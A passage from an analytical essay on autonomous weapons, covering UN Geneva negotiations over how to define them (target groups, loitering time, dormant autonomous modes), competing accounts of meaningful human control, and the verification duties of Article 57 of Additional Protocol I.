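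The drafts of summer 2026 kept this rule in subparagraph (a) and added an exclusion. A system would fall outside the category when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the resulting text "a marked step back". Turkey insisted on keeping the exclusion in full. China wanted to delete the parameters rule instead, because it might bring missiles that people control into the category.

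Most of the objections concerned the word "group". The ICRC warned that it might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. If a commander chose "tanks", a munition that picked its own tank would then fall under the exclusion. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan pointed out that armies usually define groups of targets by their characteristics, so the exclusion could cancel the parameters rule.

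In den Bosch proposed the wording "specific group of targets", but Bangladesh, the ICRC and several others wanted "group of specific targets". Bangladesh said that afternoon that the first wording might still let the system choose individual targets within a broader category, whereas the second would mean that a person had determined each one (United Nations, 2026, second transcript of the session). The chair answered that the second wording made the word "group" pointless, because the text could then just say "targets". Mexico proposed that change, and Austria and Switzerland were ready to accept it.

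The adopted text kept the chair's word order. Shortly before the adoption, in a formal session that the United Nations transcribed, he put on record how the group understood the phrase. It means a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation that they have identified. It does not mean a category or class within which the system itself determines what to strike, so choosing such a category does not take the weapon out of the definition. When the chair invited comments, Turkey spoke but did not dispute this understanding.

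The explanation addresses the Swiss and Red Cross worry about tanks in general. It doesn't give Bangladesh what it asked for, because the software may still select which tank to hit in a formation of ten. A case between a formation and a class is also difficult. Suppose a commander draws a line around a village on a map and designates every military vehicle inside it. The commander has in a sense determined a group, but the vehicles share only their type and location, nobody has seen most of them, and the munition's software must identify which objects qualify. On the chair's explanation this looks like a class with a boundary around it, so the munition would remain autonomous. A government could still argue the opposite, and the explanation is only a chair's statement about a working text that expressly allows later changes.

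### When a choice grows old

Brazil raised a different problem on 31 August, citing loitering munitions by name. It understood the exclusion as meant to leave out long-established fire-and-forget weapons, which fly so briefly that their operators have a fair idea of the scene at impact. A loitering munition might be given an equally specific target but search for it for hours or even days. Brazil said the difficulties would then be "effectively indistinguishable from those of autonomy", and especially worrying for weapons meant to attack people. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole for the same reason. The operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

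Suppose an operator picks out one truck, which then drives off at 30 kilometres an hour. After 30 seconds it is at most 250 metres away, somewhere in a circle of about 0.2 square kilometres, and the operator has probably seen the ground where the munition will strike. After 30 minutes it may be 15 kilometres away, and the circle covers about 700 square kilometres, though roads and hills would rule out much of that. The operator chose the same truck but has seen almost none of this larger area, and the software has to tell that truck from every similar one it meets.

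Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". In den Bosch proposed a shorter condition, that people determine the moment of engagement. Most of the afternoon's replies on this point criticized it. The United Kingdom said that nobody fixes the precise moment in advance for mines, loitering munitions or precision-guided weapons. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes, because their targets move. India added cruise missiles and argued that limits on engagement belonged with the measures governing use, where the draft already covered duration and area.

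Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, objected most directly. The exclusion had depended on whether a person chose the target, and it would now depend on timing as well. If a person designated a loitering munition's target but the munition chose when to attack, it would become an autonomous weapon. Pakistan read the proposal the same way and welcomed it for that reason. Bangladesh thought it might achieve too little, since an operator could satisfy it by setting a broad time window and letting the system decide when to strike within it.

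The critics were right to object to "moment", because even a soldier who marks a truck and orders an immediate dive doesn't choose the second of impact. Britain's alternative, "circumstances of engagement", was better, and Brazil preferred it too, though South Korea asked how anyone could determine circumstances on a battlefield where so much moves. Perhaps nobody can, but an operator can set conditions, such as requiring the attack to happen within five minutes and only on the stretch of road now on the screen. That would distinguish a munition finishing a dive from one still searching for a target at dusk. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack", which would at least make planners think about time. None of these phrases sets a time limit, and no delegation proposed one in that day's debate.

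Norway questioned whether fire-and-forget weapons needed to be kept out of the definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that a definition prohibits nothing by itself, so weapons that raise no particular concern about human control could be included without harm until later rules exempted them, and that narrowing a definition later would be easier than widening it. The argument is sound, but states that accept it would have to rely on rules that do not exist yet. Czechia, by contrast, warned against automatically including missile defences and similar systems, which have to respond very quickly. France pointed out that a weapon outside the definition remains subject to the law of war.

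By the end of the day the chair had narrowed the wording on time to the British and American versions. According to a further United Nations (2026) transcript, on 3 September he asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was "still doing some thinking on that". His statement before the adoption the next day explained the choice of target in detail but did not mention time or circumstances. The text he was explaining included the parameters rule and the phrase "specific group of targets", but his explanation does not support reading a time limit into the exclusion or settle whether some version of Brazil's condition survived in the sentence itself.

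### A mode that is switched off

Some loitering munitions that normally wait for an operator's approval to attack, such as the Harop, also have a fully autonomous mode. When that mode is off, such a weapon still counts as autonomous if the definition is based on what the machine can do, but not if it is based on how the machine is used in a particular mission.

China, Israel and India wanted paragraph 25 to refer to what a weapon was designed to do. The chair, In den Bosch, resisted, citing the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot at aircraft but turned out to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove and that few weapons exist specifically to kill people. In his final statement, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so a weapon's purpose and primary function do not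 matter. The group had considered wording about purpose and primary function but had not adopted it.

Taken literally, this makes the Harop an autonomous weapon on every flight, even one on which an operator approves the only strike. The Super aEgis II sentry gun would also be autonomous, whichever mode its customers chose, because switching off a weapon's autonomous functions doesn't remove the capability.

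The exclusion for chosen targets is harder to apply to a weapon as a whole, because it concerns the people "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", and their choice of target belongs to a single attack. If the exclusion applies attack by attack, the Harop would leave the category when an operator picks out a particular launcher and re-enter it when someone next sends it to look for radars. That reading fits the wording of the exclusion fairly well. It would be awkward for rules on design or purchase, which have to apply before anyone has planned an attack. For those rules, it makes more sense to classify the weapon by what it is capable of doing.

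Even whether a weapon has an autonomous capability can be unclear. A mode that the operator can select from a menu clearly counts. A mode that the manufacturer has locked, with the code held by a ministry, probably counts too, since the ministry could enable it within minutes. If the software is missing but could be added later, the munition presumably becomes autonomous when the update is installed. It would look the same afterwards, so a foreign inspector would have no obvious way to detect the change.

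This matters most for munitions that propose targets and wait for consent. Such a munition can search for a kind of object, recognise it and dive at it. Only the requirement to wait separates it from a weapon that attacks whatever it finds. If the software contains no way around that requirement, the munition is not capable of striking without a person's consent. If the munition is set to continue without approval when it loses the radio link, it has that capability from the start, and it would be wrong to call it guided merely because the link usually works.

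The American directive is less clear about these cases. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so a munition with an autonomous mode in reserve arguably meets both definitions. Since most autonomous weapons need senior approval and semi-autonomous ones do not, the sensible reading is to classify each mode separately and require approval for the autonomous one. The Red Cross definition also seems to apply to the mode in use, because it depends on whether the user has chosen the target.

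### The five arrangements under each definition

The table assumes that each munition has only the mode shown and that its link keeps working. For paragraph 25, it uses the chair's explanation and does not account for the dispute about time.

| Arrangement | US directive | Red Cross definition | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered to impact | Not covered | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Marked target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
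| Designated group | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous | Outside, if the attackers identified the group themselves |
| Category with consent | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Category and area | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if someone can stop it | Autonomous | Inside |

The three definitions agree on the clear cases. Under all of them, a Harpy hunting radars is autonomous, while a hand-flown FPV drone and an ordinary Switchblade strike, in which an operator chooses a target on the screen, are not. Governments that say they cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is are arguing about a fairly narrow range of weapons, though armies are likely to want many of them.

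The definitions disagree most plainly when an operator designates a group of targets. Suppose an operator designates a convoy of eight trucks and the munition hits the fifth. For the Pentagon, and on the chair's explanation of paragraph 25, a person chose the target by choosing the convoy. On the Red Cross definition, the user did not choose the fifth truck and may not know that the munition will pick it. Which truck the software selects hardly matters if all eight carry ammunition and nobody else is on the road, but it matters a great deal if the fifth, about which the operator never made a decision, has stopped beside a school bus. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that the legal duty to check a target applies to the actual person or object selected, which gives the Red Cross view some support.

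A group of targets can also break up while the munition is in the air. When a tank formation scatters, a munition that follows one of its tanks is still attacking something that people identified. If it loses them all and begins to search for anything that looks like a tank, its target is now a category, and by the chair's explanation it has become an autonomous weapon without anyone touching a control. The American directive leaves this case open.

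A marked target is the simplest case of Brazil's problem. It is listed in the table as non-autonomous because the munition usually dives within seconds. If the same mission lasts three hours, with the munition looking for one particular truck whose image the operator has stored, the classification is less certain. Under the directive, the weapon would probably still be semi-autonomous because the operator selected an individual target, unless that classification depends on the clause about what the sensor will see when it switches on. The weapon only partly fits the Red Cross definition, because the user knows the target but not the time or place of the strike. Paragraph 25 does not cover the weapon if choosing the target is enough, but does cover it if people must also determine the circumstances.

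The opposite mismatch arises with a munition that waits for approval, which counts as guided under all three definitions however little the approval involves. Its operator may have two seconds and a blurred picture, while the operator who designated the convoy studied it for ten minutes and then let the software pick a truck. Under the Red Cross definition, the convoy mission would probably count as autonomous and the two-second approval would not. That is a defensible description of which step the machine performed, but the convoy operator understood far more about what the weapon was going to destroy.

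## What makes human control meaningful

People who call for "meaningful" human control want to rule out an approval made in two seconds from a blurred picture, but they disagree about what control requires. Some ask for better information, some for more time or the power to abort, and some for software that responds to the right things.

### Control over each attack

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into diplomacy with a 2013 paper on British policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), found an earlier use in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02, but they credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list the group's three requirements:

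- **Information.** The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing any particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

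Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack, which could include several target objects. In a passage that Horowitz and Scharre quote, it said control would cease to be meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". The purpose is to have a person consider the target and its surroundings at roughly the time of the strike. Treating every launch of a small loitering munition as a single attack under a single decision would not serve that purpose, though someone could argue that it fits the wording because the munition explodes only once.

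Two missions show how the accounts differ. In the first, the marked truck, the operator marks an ammunition truck on a farm track, the commander approves, and the munition dives within seconds. The second is a *search mission*, which fits the category and area arrangement. An officer orders a munition to attack army trucks anywhere in a stretch of farmland four kilometres by three within the next 30 minutes. Nobody then watches the video or approves the strike.

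An attack on the marked truck meets Article 36's requirements if the operator has properly examined the surroundings. In the search mission, the officer acts by launching the munition and can answer for the result. But the mission fails the information requirement, because no particular truck has been identified at launch and nobody can say why the munition will attack the one it does or who will be standing next to it.

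A year later, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, published a stricter standard. Whoever directs the attack needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and has to be able to respond if anything there has changed since the planning. The standard also requires active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. If read literally, it rules out even the attack on the marked truck, because nobody has looked at the lane behind the barn and an abort order no longer works in the last four seconds.

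### Enough information for a lawful decision

Horowitz and Scharre objected that no army has ever had that kind of awareness, and that nobody could call back a stone from a catapult either. They worked in the other direction, looking at how people already use weapons and asking what the accepted uses have in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has a few seconds and relies entirely on sensors and computers. When a pilot bombs a fixed target, lawyers and planners may have chosen it days earlier. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count all of these as under meaningful control, and draw three conditions from them:

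1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

Meaningful human control does not require the ability to abort. It also does not require any one person to have all the information, since the commander can rely on the operator's view of the truck and each is responsible for their own part.

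The strike on the marked truck passes the test, and would pass even if the munition could not turn away. Whether the search mission passes depends on what the officer knows. If grain lorries use the same tracks as army trucks, the officer can't be sure that the strike will be lawful, and the second condition fails. If reconnaissance crews have watched the area since dawn and seen only an enemy supply column, the condition might be met. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open the level at which people must exercise control. It could be the rules for a whole campaign, the order for one attack, or the design of the weapon. The officer clearly controls the order to search, but has much less control over which truck the munition hits.

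Horowitz and Scharre's second condition uses the law as its standard, which raises the question of what "meaningful human control" adds to the law. They describe two schools of thought. One treats meaningful control as a principle of design and use that helps people obey the existing rules. The other treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that lacked it would be illegal even if its use complied with every other rule. Horowitz and Scharre don't choose between them, but their conditions fit the first school better. On that reading, meaningful control is mostly a guide for engineers and trainers to what a lawful attacker needs from them. This is useful, but it gives no reason to reject a search mission in which every strike would be lawful.

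### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from philosophy instead of military practice, borrowing John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger and still be unable to. The failure to act comes from that person's mind, but the process behind it doesn't respond to reasons as it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include machines, so that the operator, the screen, the radio link and the munition form one decision-making system. They set two conditions for this system.

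The *tracking* condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They took the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns what would have happened if things had been different. For a munition it comes to roughly this:

- If there were good reason to strike, the system would strike.
- If there were good reason not to strike, it would hold back.

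Both statements must be true across a reasonable range of situations, including ones that never occur. A munition that hits a lawful target may still fail this test, because it might have hit an unlawful one in the same way. The paper's example is software trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its results were good, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in them and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

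The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates it, that person must understand the system's capabilities and be in the right position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. The choice that makes someone responsible may come well before the harm, as when a drunk driver who can no longer steer is answerable for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give pilots a similar duty to check, before relying on an automatic collision-avoidance system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, an operator who launches a munition without asking how late it can be aborted can't later use a lack of time as an excuse.

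In the case of the marked truck, tracking is a matter of degree. Suppose the dive takes 12 seconds and an abort takes 4, as in the earlier example. The system can respond to a cyclist who appears in the first 8 seconds, but not later. If the operator looks away, the system does not respond to any cyclist, even though the abort command still works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to decide how much responsiveness is enough.

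In the search mission, no person can respond to anything for up to 30 minutes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) treats this interval, and what might change during it, as central to control over any projectile. During this time, the munition responds only to what its software recognises. If the software recognises an army truck but not a school bus, a bus beside the truck will not affect the strike, and the mission fails the tracking condition.

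However, the reasons that count need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for those of designers, programmers and lawmakers. Software that reliably held back for buses, wounded soldiers and everything else that matters could therefore satisfy the tracking condition with nobody watching, and the tracing condition would require only someone who understood the software and could answer for it. No small munition is close to this, but the account does not rule it out in principle, because it locates control in the system's responses rather than in a person's act of choosing.

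Including so many people also means that their reasons can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that tracking can work close to the machine and fail further up the chain, as when a munition follows its operator's commands exactly but the operator ignores the commander's ban on strikes near the farmhouse. The paper also relays an argument that the reasons must justify an action, not merely motivate someone. On that view, a munition that faithfully serves an operator who doesn't care about cyclists is not under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under control and still serve bad ends. Their position seems preferable for weapons, because a court would want to be able to say that a soldier who deliberately shot a civilian was in control of the rifle.

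### Control that varies with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give the person three jobs in every case: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, to be someone whom a court can hold accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. How much control those jobs require depends on the mission. They propose if-then rules for choosing among a slightly modified version of Noel Sharkey's five levels of supervision, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

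Their default is that a person must choose the target, either alone or from several that software suggests. Any less human control needs an exception that states have agreed on for a specific type of weapon and use. Approving a target that software has picked might be enough if planners had already chosen it, or if the mission took place in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. The power to veto an attack might be enough on its own for systems that only shoot down incoming shells and missiles. They treat loitering as a reason for more control because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon circles.

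Under these rules, the marked truck gets the highest rating. Amoroso and Tamburrini give that rating to missiles that lock on to a target a person has already selected, and even to a salvo fired at one specific line of tanks that the missiles divide among themselves. The search mission fails the rules. They find a "missing link" even when a Brimstone missile searches an area its user has designated, although the Brimstone can't loiter and its user must be fairly sure that targets are there. They admit that the Brimstone is a borderline case. A munition that can circle for half an hour fails more clearly.

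The default also restricts a munition that finds trucks by itself and waits for approval of each strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow this only as an agreed exception, although none of the official definitions treats it as autonomous. They warn of automation bias, which seems a particular risk when the operator sees only the truck the munition proposes.

The joint report by SIPRI and the Red Cross puts less weight on who chooses. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, look for ways to reduce the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will strike, or to make up for it, and find three kinds:

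- limits on the weapon's use, such as the type of target, the size of the area, the duration, and a way to deactivate it
- limits on the setting, such as using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out for the duration
- arrangements that let a person supervise the weapon and step in

The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. The measures can partly substitute for one another, so a weapon used over empty sea needs less supervision than one used over a road. But Boulanin and colleagues think human supervision is necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" settings.

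The marked truck poses little difficulty here, because the user knows the target and roughly when the strike will happen. The search mission fails because farmland is neither static nor predictable and nobody is watching, even though the mission is limited in area, duration and type of target. If someone watched the video and could stop the strike, the mission might pass on legal grounds, though the authors think ethics may require more when a weapon endangers people. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject it, because they accept a veto alone only for defence against incoming projectiles.

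### Judgment, control and command

The United States avoids the word "control". Its directive says that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the United States told other governments in Geneva that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgment suited every context. This wording easily covers decisions that people make in advance, and it requires thought, whereas someone could hold a switch without thinking. But an operator who sees a cyclist three seconds before a munition hits a truck may correctly judge that the strike should stop and still be unable to stop it. The UN's disarmament research institute, in a passage that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, preferred "control" partly because "judgment" is more passive. The American requirement is also about design, so a munition could meet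 it and then go to a unit that had no time to exercise judgment, although other parts of the directive deal with training and procedures.

The marked truck case easily meets the American standard. Whether the search mission meets it depends on what counts as appropriate, and in practice senior officials would largely decide that, because most autonomous weapons need their approval.

The negotiators in Geneva have settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This improves on either "judgement" or "control" alone, because it covers both thought and the power to act on it. But it drops "meaningful", which implies a minimum below which control doesn't count. "Context-appropriate" sets no such minimum, so a government could say, perhaps rightly, that very little control is appropriate over an empty sea. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses both ideas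 in its doctrine, promising "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement", and 42 states still called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026), which has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, nevertheless urged governments to adopt the September 2026 draft, whose paragraph 36 recognised the need for human control and judgment. The group Article 36 said early on that "appropriate" or "necessary" human involvement could express the same idea as "meaningful", so in its view the adjective mattered less than the conditions behind it.

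*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a bigger change, replacing "control" with "command". The model is the instructions that patients leave for a time when they can no longer decide about their own treatment. Commanders, advisers and engineers would work through a weapon's likely decisions in simulation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones. They would then authorise certain actions in an "advance control directive". This would give them time to think, but, like patients, they would have to imagine the situation in which the directive will apply.

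Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for something looser. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a superior says what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines similarly, letting them operate autonomously within the commander's intent. They argue that constant supervision requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, slows the force down, and undermines the reason for having autonomous machines. They set three requirements: machines with enough autonomy to interpret an intent, responsible design that people can trust, and good communication in both directions. Accountability would rest more on the controls and norms of the whole military unit than on one person's ability to understand and stop a machine.

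Their own example shows what this gives up. A driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and its commander wants it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey and recommend what to do. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards. That is sensible for an ambulance, but the equivalent for a munition would be to cross the boundary of its search area because a good target lay just beyond it and the radio was down. Approval afterwards would not help anyone there. A command model for weapons would need some limits that the machine may never reinterpret, and those limits are a form of control.

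A cheap munition that matches shapes against a stored profile can't interpret an intent, so it seems to fail the first of the three requirements. If it does, sending it on a search mission isn't command, even though the officer states a purpose and some bounds and leaves the rest to the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised a Dutch proposal on similar grounds. It placed meaningful control in the planning stage, which works for a target whose position is known in advance but offers little when the weapon has to find its own. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) rejects the idea that a chain of command can replace control. The campaign told the Geneva meeting in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon.

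### Where the verdicts part

Most of the accounts that give a clear answer reject the search mission over farmland. A harder test is a half-hour search of an equally large area of desert, where reconnaissance has found an enemy supply column and no civilians for many kilometres.

| Account | Marked truck | Search over farmland | Search over empty desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes | Fails | Unclear |
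| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fails, unless the officer knows the area very well | Passes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the operator is watching | Fails with simple software | Depends on the software |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes | Fails without supervision | May pass on legal grounds |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Passes | Officials decide | Officials decide, probably in favour |
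| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Passes | Probably fails | May pass |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes | Passes only if the machine can follow an intent | The same |

Suppose that, in the desert, one of the drivers hears the munition, stops the truck, climbs out and raises both hands. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the officer still had enough information at the time to make an informed decision, so the strike was under meaningful control even though it went badly. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it matters whether the software would have recognised the raised hands and held back. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have required a person to approve the strike even in the desert, so that somebody could check for soldiers who were surrendering or wounded.

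The disagreement therefore comes from three different premises. Horowitz and Scharre judge control by what people knew when they decided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge it by whether the whole system would have responded to the driver. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a person must be there to respond, and their premise is partly moral, so better software would not remove the requirement. Boulanin and colleagues report both a legal and an ethical perspective, which lead to different answers. The disagreement matters little for the marked truck, because the person who decides is also watching seconds before the strike.

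Of the three premises, the one about what people knew is the weakest guide for loitering munitions. It was drawn from weapons that mostly hit something soon after someone fires them, so people know nearly the same things at launch and at impact. When a munition circles for half an hour, what people know at launch can differ from what they know at impact.

### Vague, too strict, or only a button

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that critics often call "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Supporters can correctly answer that the law of war already depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders manage to apply. But those words have decades of manuals, training and argument behind them, and "meaningful"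 has far less. It would be better to replace the adjective with conditions for each kind of mission, as Amoroso and Tamburrini and the SIPRI report attempt to do, so that any remaining arguments would be about specific limits. For a loitering munition, an army could state how recently someone must have looked at the target, how large the search area may be, who has to be watching, and how long before impact an abort must still work.

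Amoroso and Tamburrini also see some value in the vagueness, because governments with different views could discuss "human control" without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. The vagueness is less useful once governments have to write a rule that an officer has to follow.

The strictest versions of meaningful control would, as critics say, forbid accepted weapons. Mortars would be illegal if every attacker needed full awareness and a means of aborting the attack. But a mortar crew decides roughly where the bomb will fall, and the bomb usually lands within a minute, without searching for or selecting a target. Abort commands are needed because some weapons search for a long time after launch, so a rule can require them for those weapons and exempt mortars. Agreed exceptions can cover the defensive systems that shoot down rockets.

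The standard would still exclude some weapons, such as a Brimstone in its search mode, but their acceptance is less settled than the objection assumes. The first Brimstone could only find its own targets and was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a change that would let a person select the target. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines, which were once ordinary equipment.

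Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. This person fires every shot but has no meaningful control. If an operator's approval amounts to this, a rule that requires approval achieves very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person's involvement guarantees nothing when the machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to replace "human in the loop" with "meaningful human control". The change might help, because the person pressing the button is fully in the loop yet lacks meaningful control. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes "mindful human control" to put the human mind back at the centre of the decision. "Mindful" describes the problem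 well, but an inspector can check a clock and a video recording much more easily than a state of mind.

The best reply, which draws on the tracking condition, is that an approval counts as control if the operator had the information, time and authority to refuse, and would have refused when it mattered. If software proposes 50 trucks as targets, all are lawful, and the operator approves all 50, the record doesn't show whether the operator was checking. An instructor can test this during an exercise by adding an ambulance to the proposed targets. A fighter pilot who fires at a distant aircraft also presses a button in response to a machine, but the pilot weighs what the sensors show against everything else he or she knows, and sometimes decides not to fire.

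Requiring an operator to press a button before each strike is of some use even if the operator presses it without thinking. The munition will not attack while the operator is asleep or cut off, and one person can press only so fast. An army that removed the button because its operators pressed it too readily would lose these limits without gaining better judgment.

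## When the law requires the target to be checked

The law of war requires people to check what they are about to attack, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the checks. No rule requires an operator to press a button before each strike. Lawyers mostly agree on the list but disagree about when the checks must be complete and whether software may carry out any of them. The disagreement matters a great deal to an officer who wants to send a munition after trucks that nobody has seen yet.

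### Article 57 in order

The article begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, then turns to individual attacks. People who "plan or decide upon" an attack have three duties before it starts:

1. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that it has no special protection, as a hospital does.
2. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum.
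3. They must not launch an attack that they can expect to be disproportionate.

If it later becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it, for example because a warning would give an ammunition truck time to drive away. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

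"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. According to the ICRC, these can include how important and urgent it is to destroy the target. A platoon with only one drone does not have to check the target with a second. The drafters also chose to require effort rather than a guaranteed result. Sari recounts that Britain objected to a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" correct identification, because it implied an unrealistic absolute obligation. Attackers who do everything feasible and still hit a civilian car by mistake have therefore not broken the duty to verify.

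The law does not settle how sure attackers must be that a target is lawful, and Sari compares the competing standards. Under a 1987 ICRC commentary, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Under Britain's military manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States wants a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against any single threshold, and Sari agrees that the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This is sensible, since soldiers under fire from a truck can accept more doubt than soldiers it does not immediately threaten, but it gives engineers no fixed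 threshold to build into a munition.

Under the British manual, the duty to take precautions falls on anyone with discretion over the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. On the farm track, that means both the commander who approves the strike and the operator, if the operator is free to hold back. The wording on cancelling an attack is not limited to planners and decision-makers, so it also covers an operator who only carries out the commander's decision.

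### The four parts of verification

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four parts:

- gathering information about the object and its surroundings
- judging how reliable that information is
- *legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective
- *individuation*, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that people checked

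In a planned NATO operation, different people do this work over days or weeks. Analysts build a file on a possible target, other specialists test the sources, and commanders and lawyers decide whether an attack would be lawful. They all work from a file, so somebody still has to look at the actual building or vehicle just before the strike and confirm that it is the right one. Sari argues that only this check completes the duty. When a target appears suddenly, the same four steps may take minutes. On the farm track, the operator and the commander go through all of them with one tablet.

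The argument depends on the claim that the duty concerns individual objects. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but that doesn't show whether the thing in front of the camera is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the treaty's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and in court rulings. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none. In a later case about Sarajevo, the tribunal's appeal judges refused to decide whether particular attacks were lawful based on the character of the whole zone. These cases are good evidence that a category is not enough, but they involved weapons that people aimed, so they don't settle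 whether a machine may do the checking.

If a munition selects which truck to attack, nobody can check that particular truck when activating the munition. The officer can decide beforehand that army trucks of a certain type are lawful targets, but nobody has confirmed that the object the munition will dive at is one of them. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to check the target at activation, and that the duty remains until a person or a machine has classified the actual object.

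The later steps of Article 57 then have to wait too, because an officer can't weigh the harm around a truck without knowing where the truck will be. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The munition can send its picture back to a person, which is slow. It can weigh the harm itself, which is beyond present software because the rule requires value judgements. Or it can break off whenever it detects anything civilian nearby, which is technically easier but would rule out many strikes, because even an empty road has civilian fences, crops and power lines around it.

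### What two weapons leave to the machine

Sari compares two simplified missions. One is based on the Harpy, which seeks out and attacks radars. The other is based on Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with recognition software. A pilot normally assigns each SPICE-250 a particular target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

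| Task | Harpy mission | SPICE-250 mission |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which categories are lawful targets | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Setting how certain a match must be | People, before launch | People, before launch |
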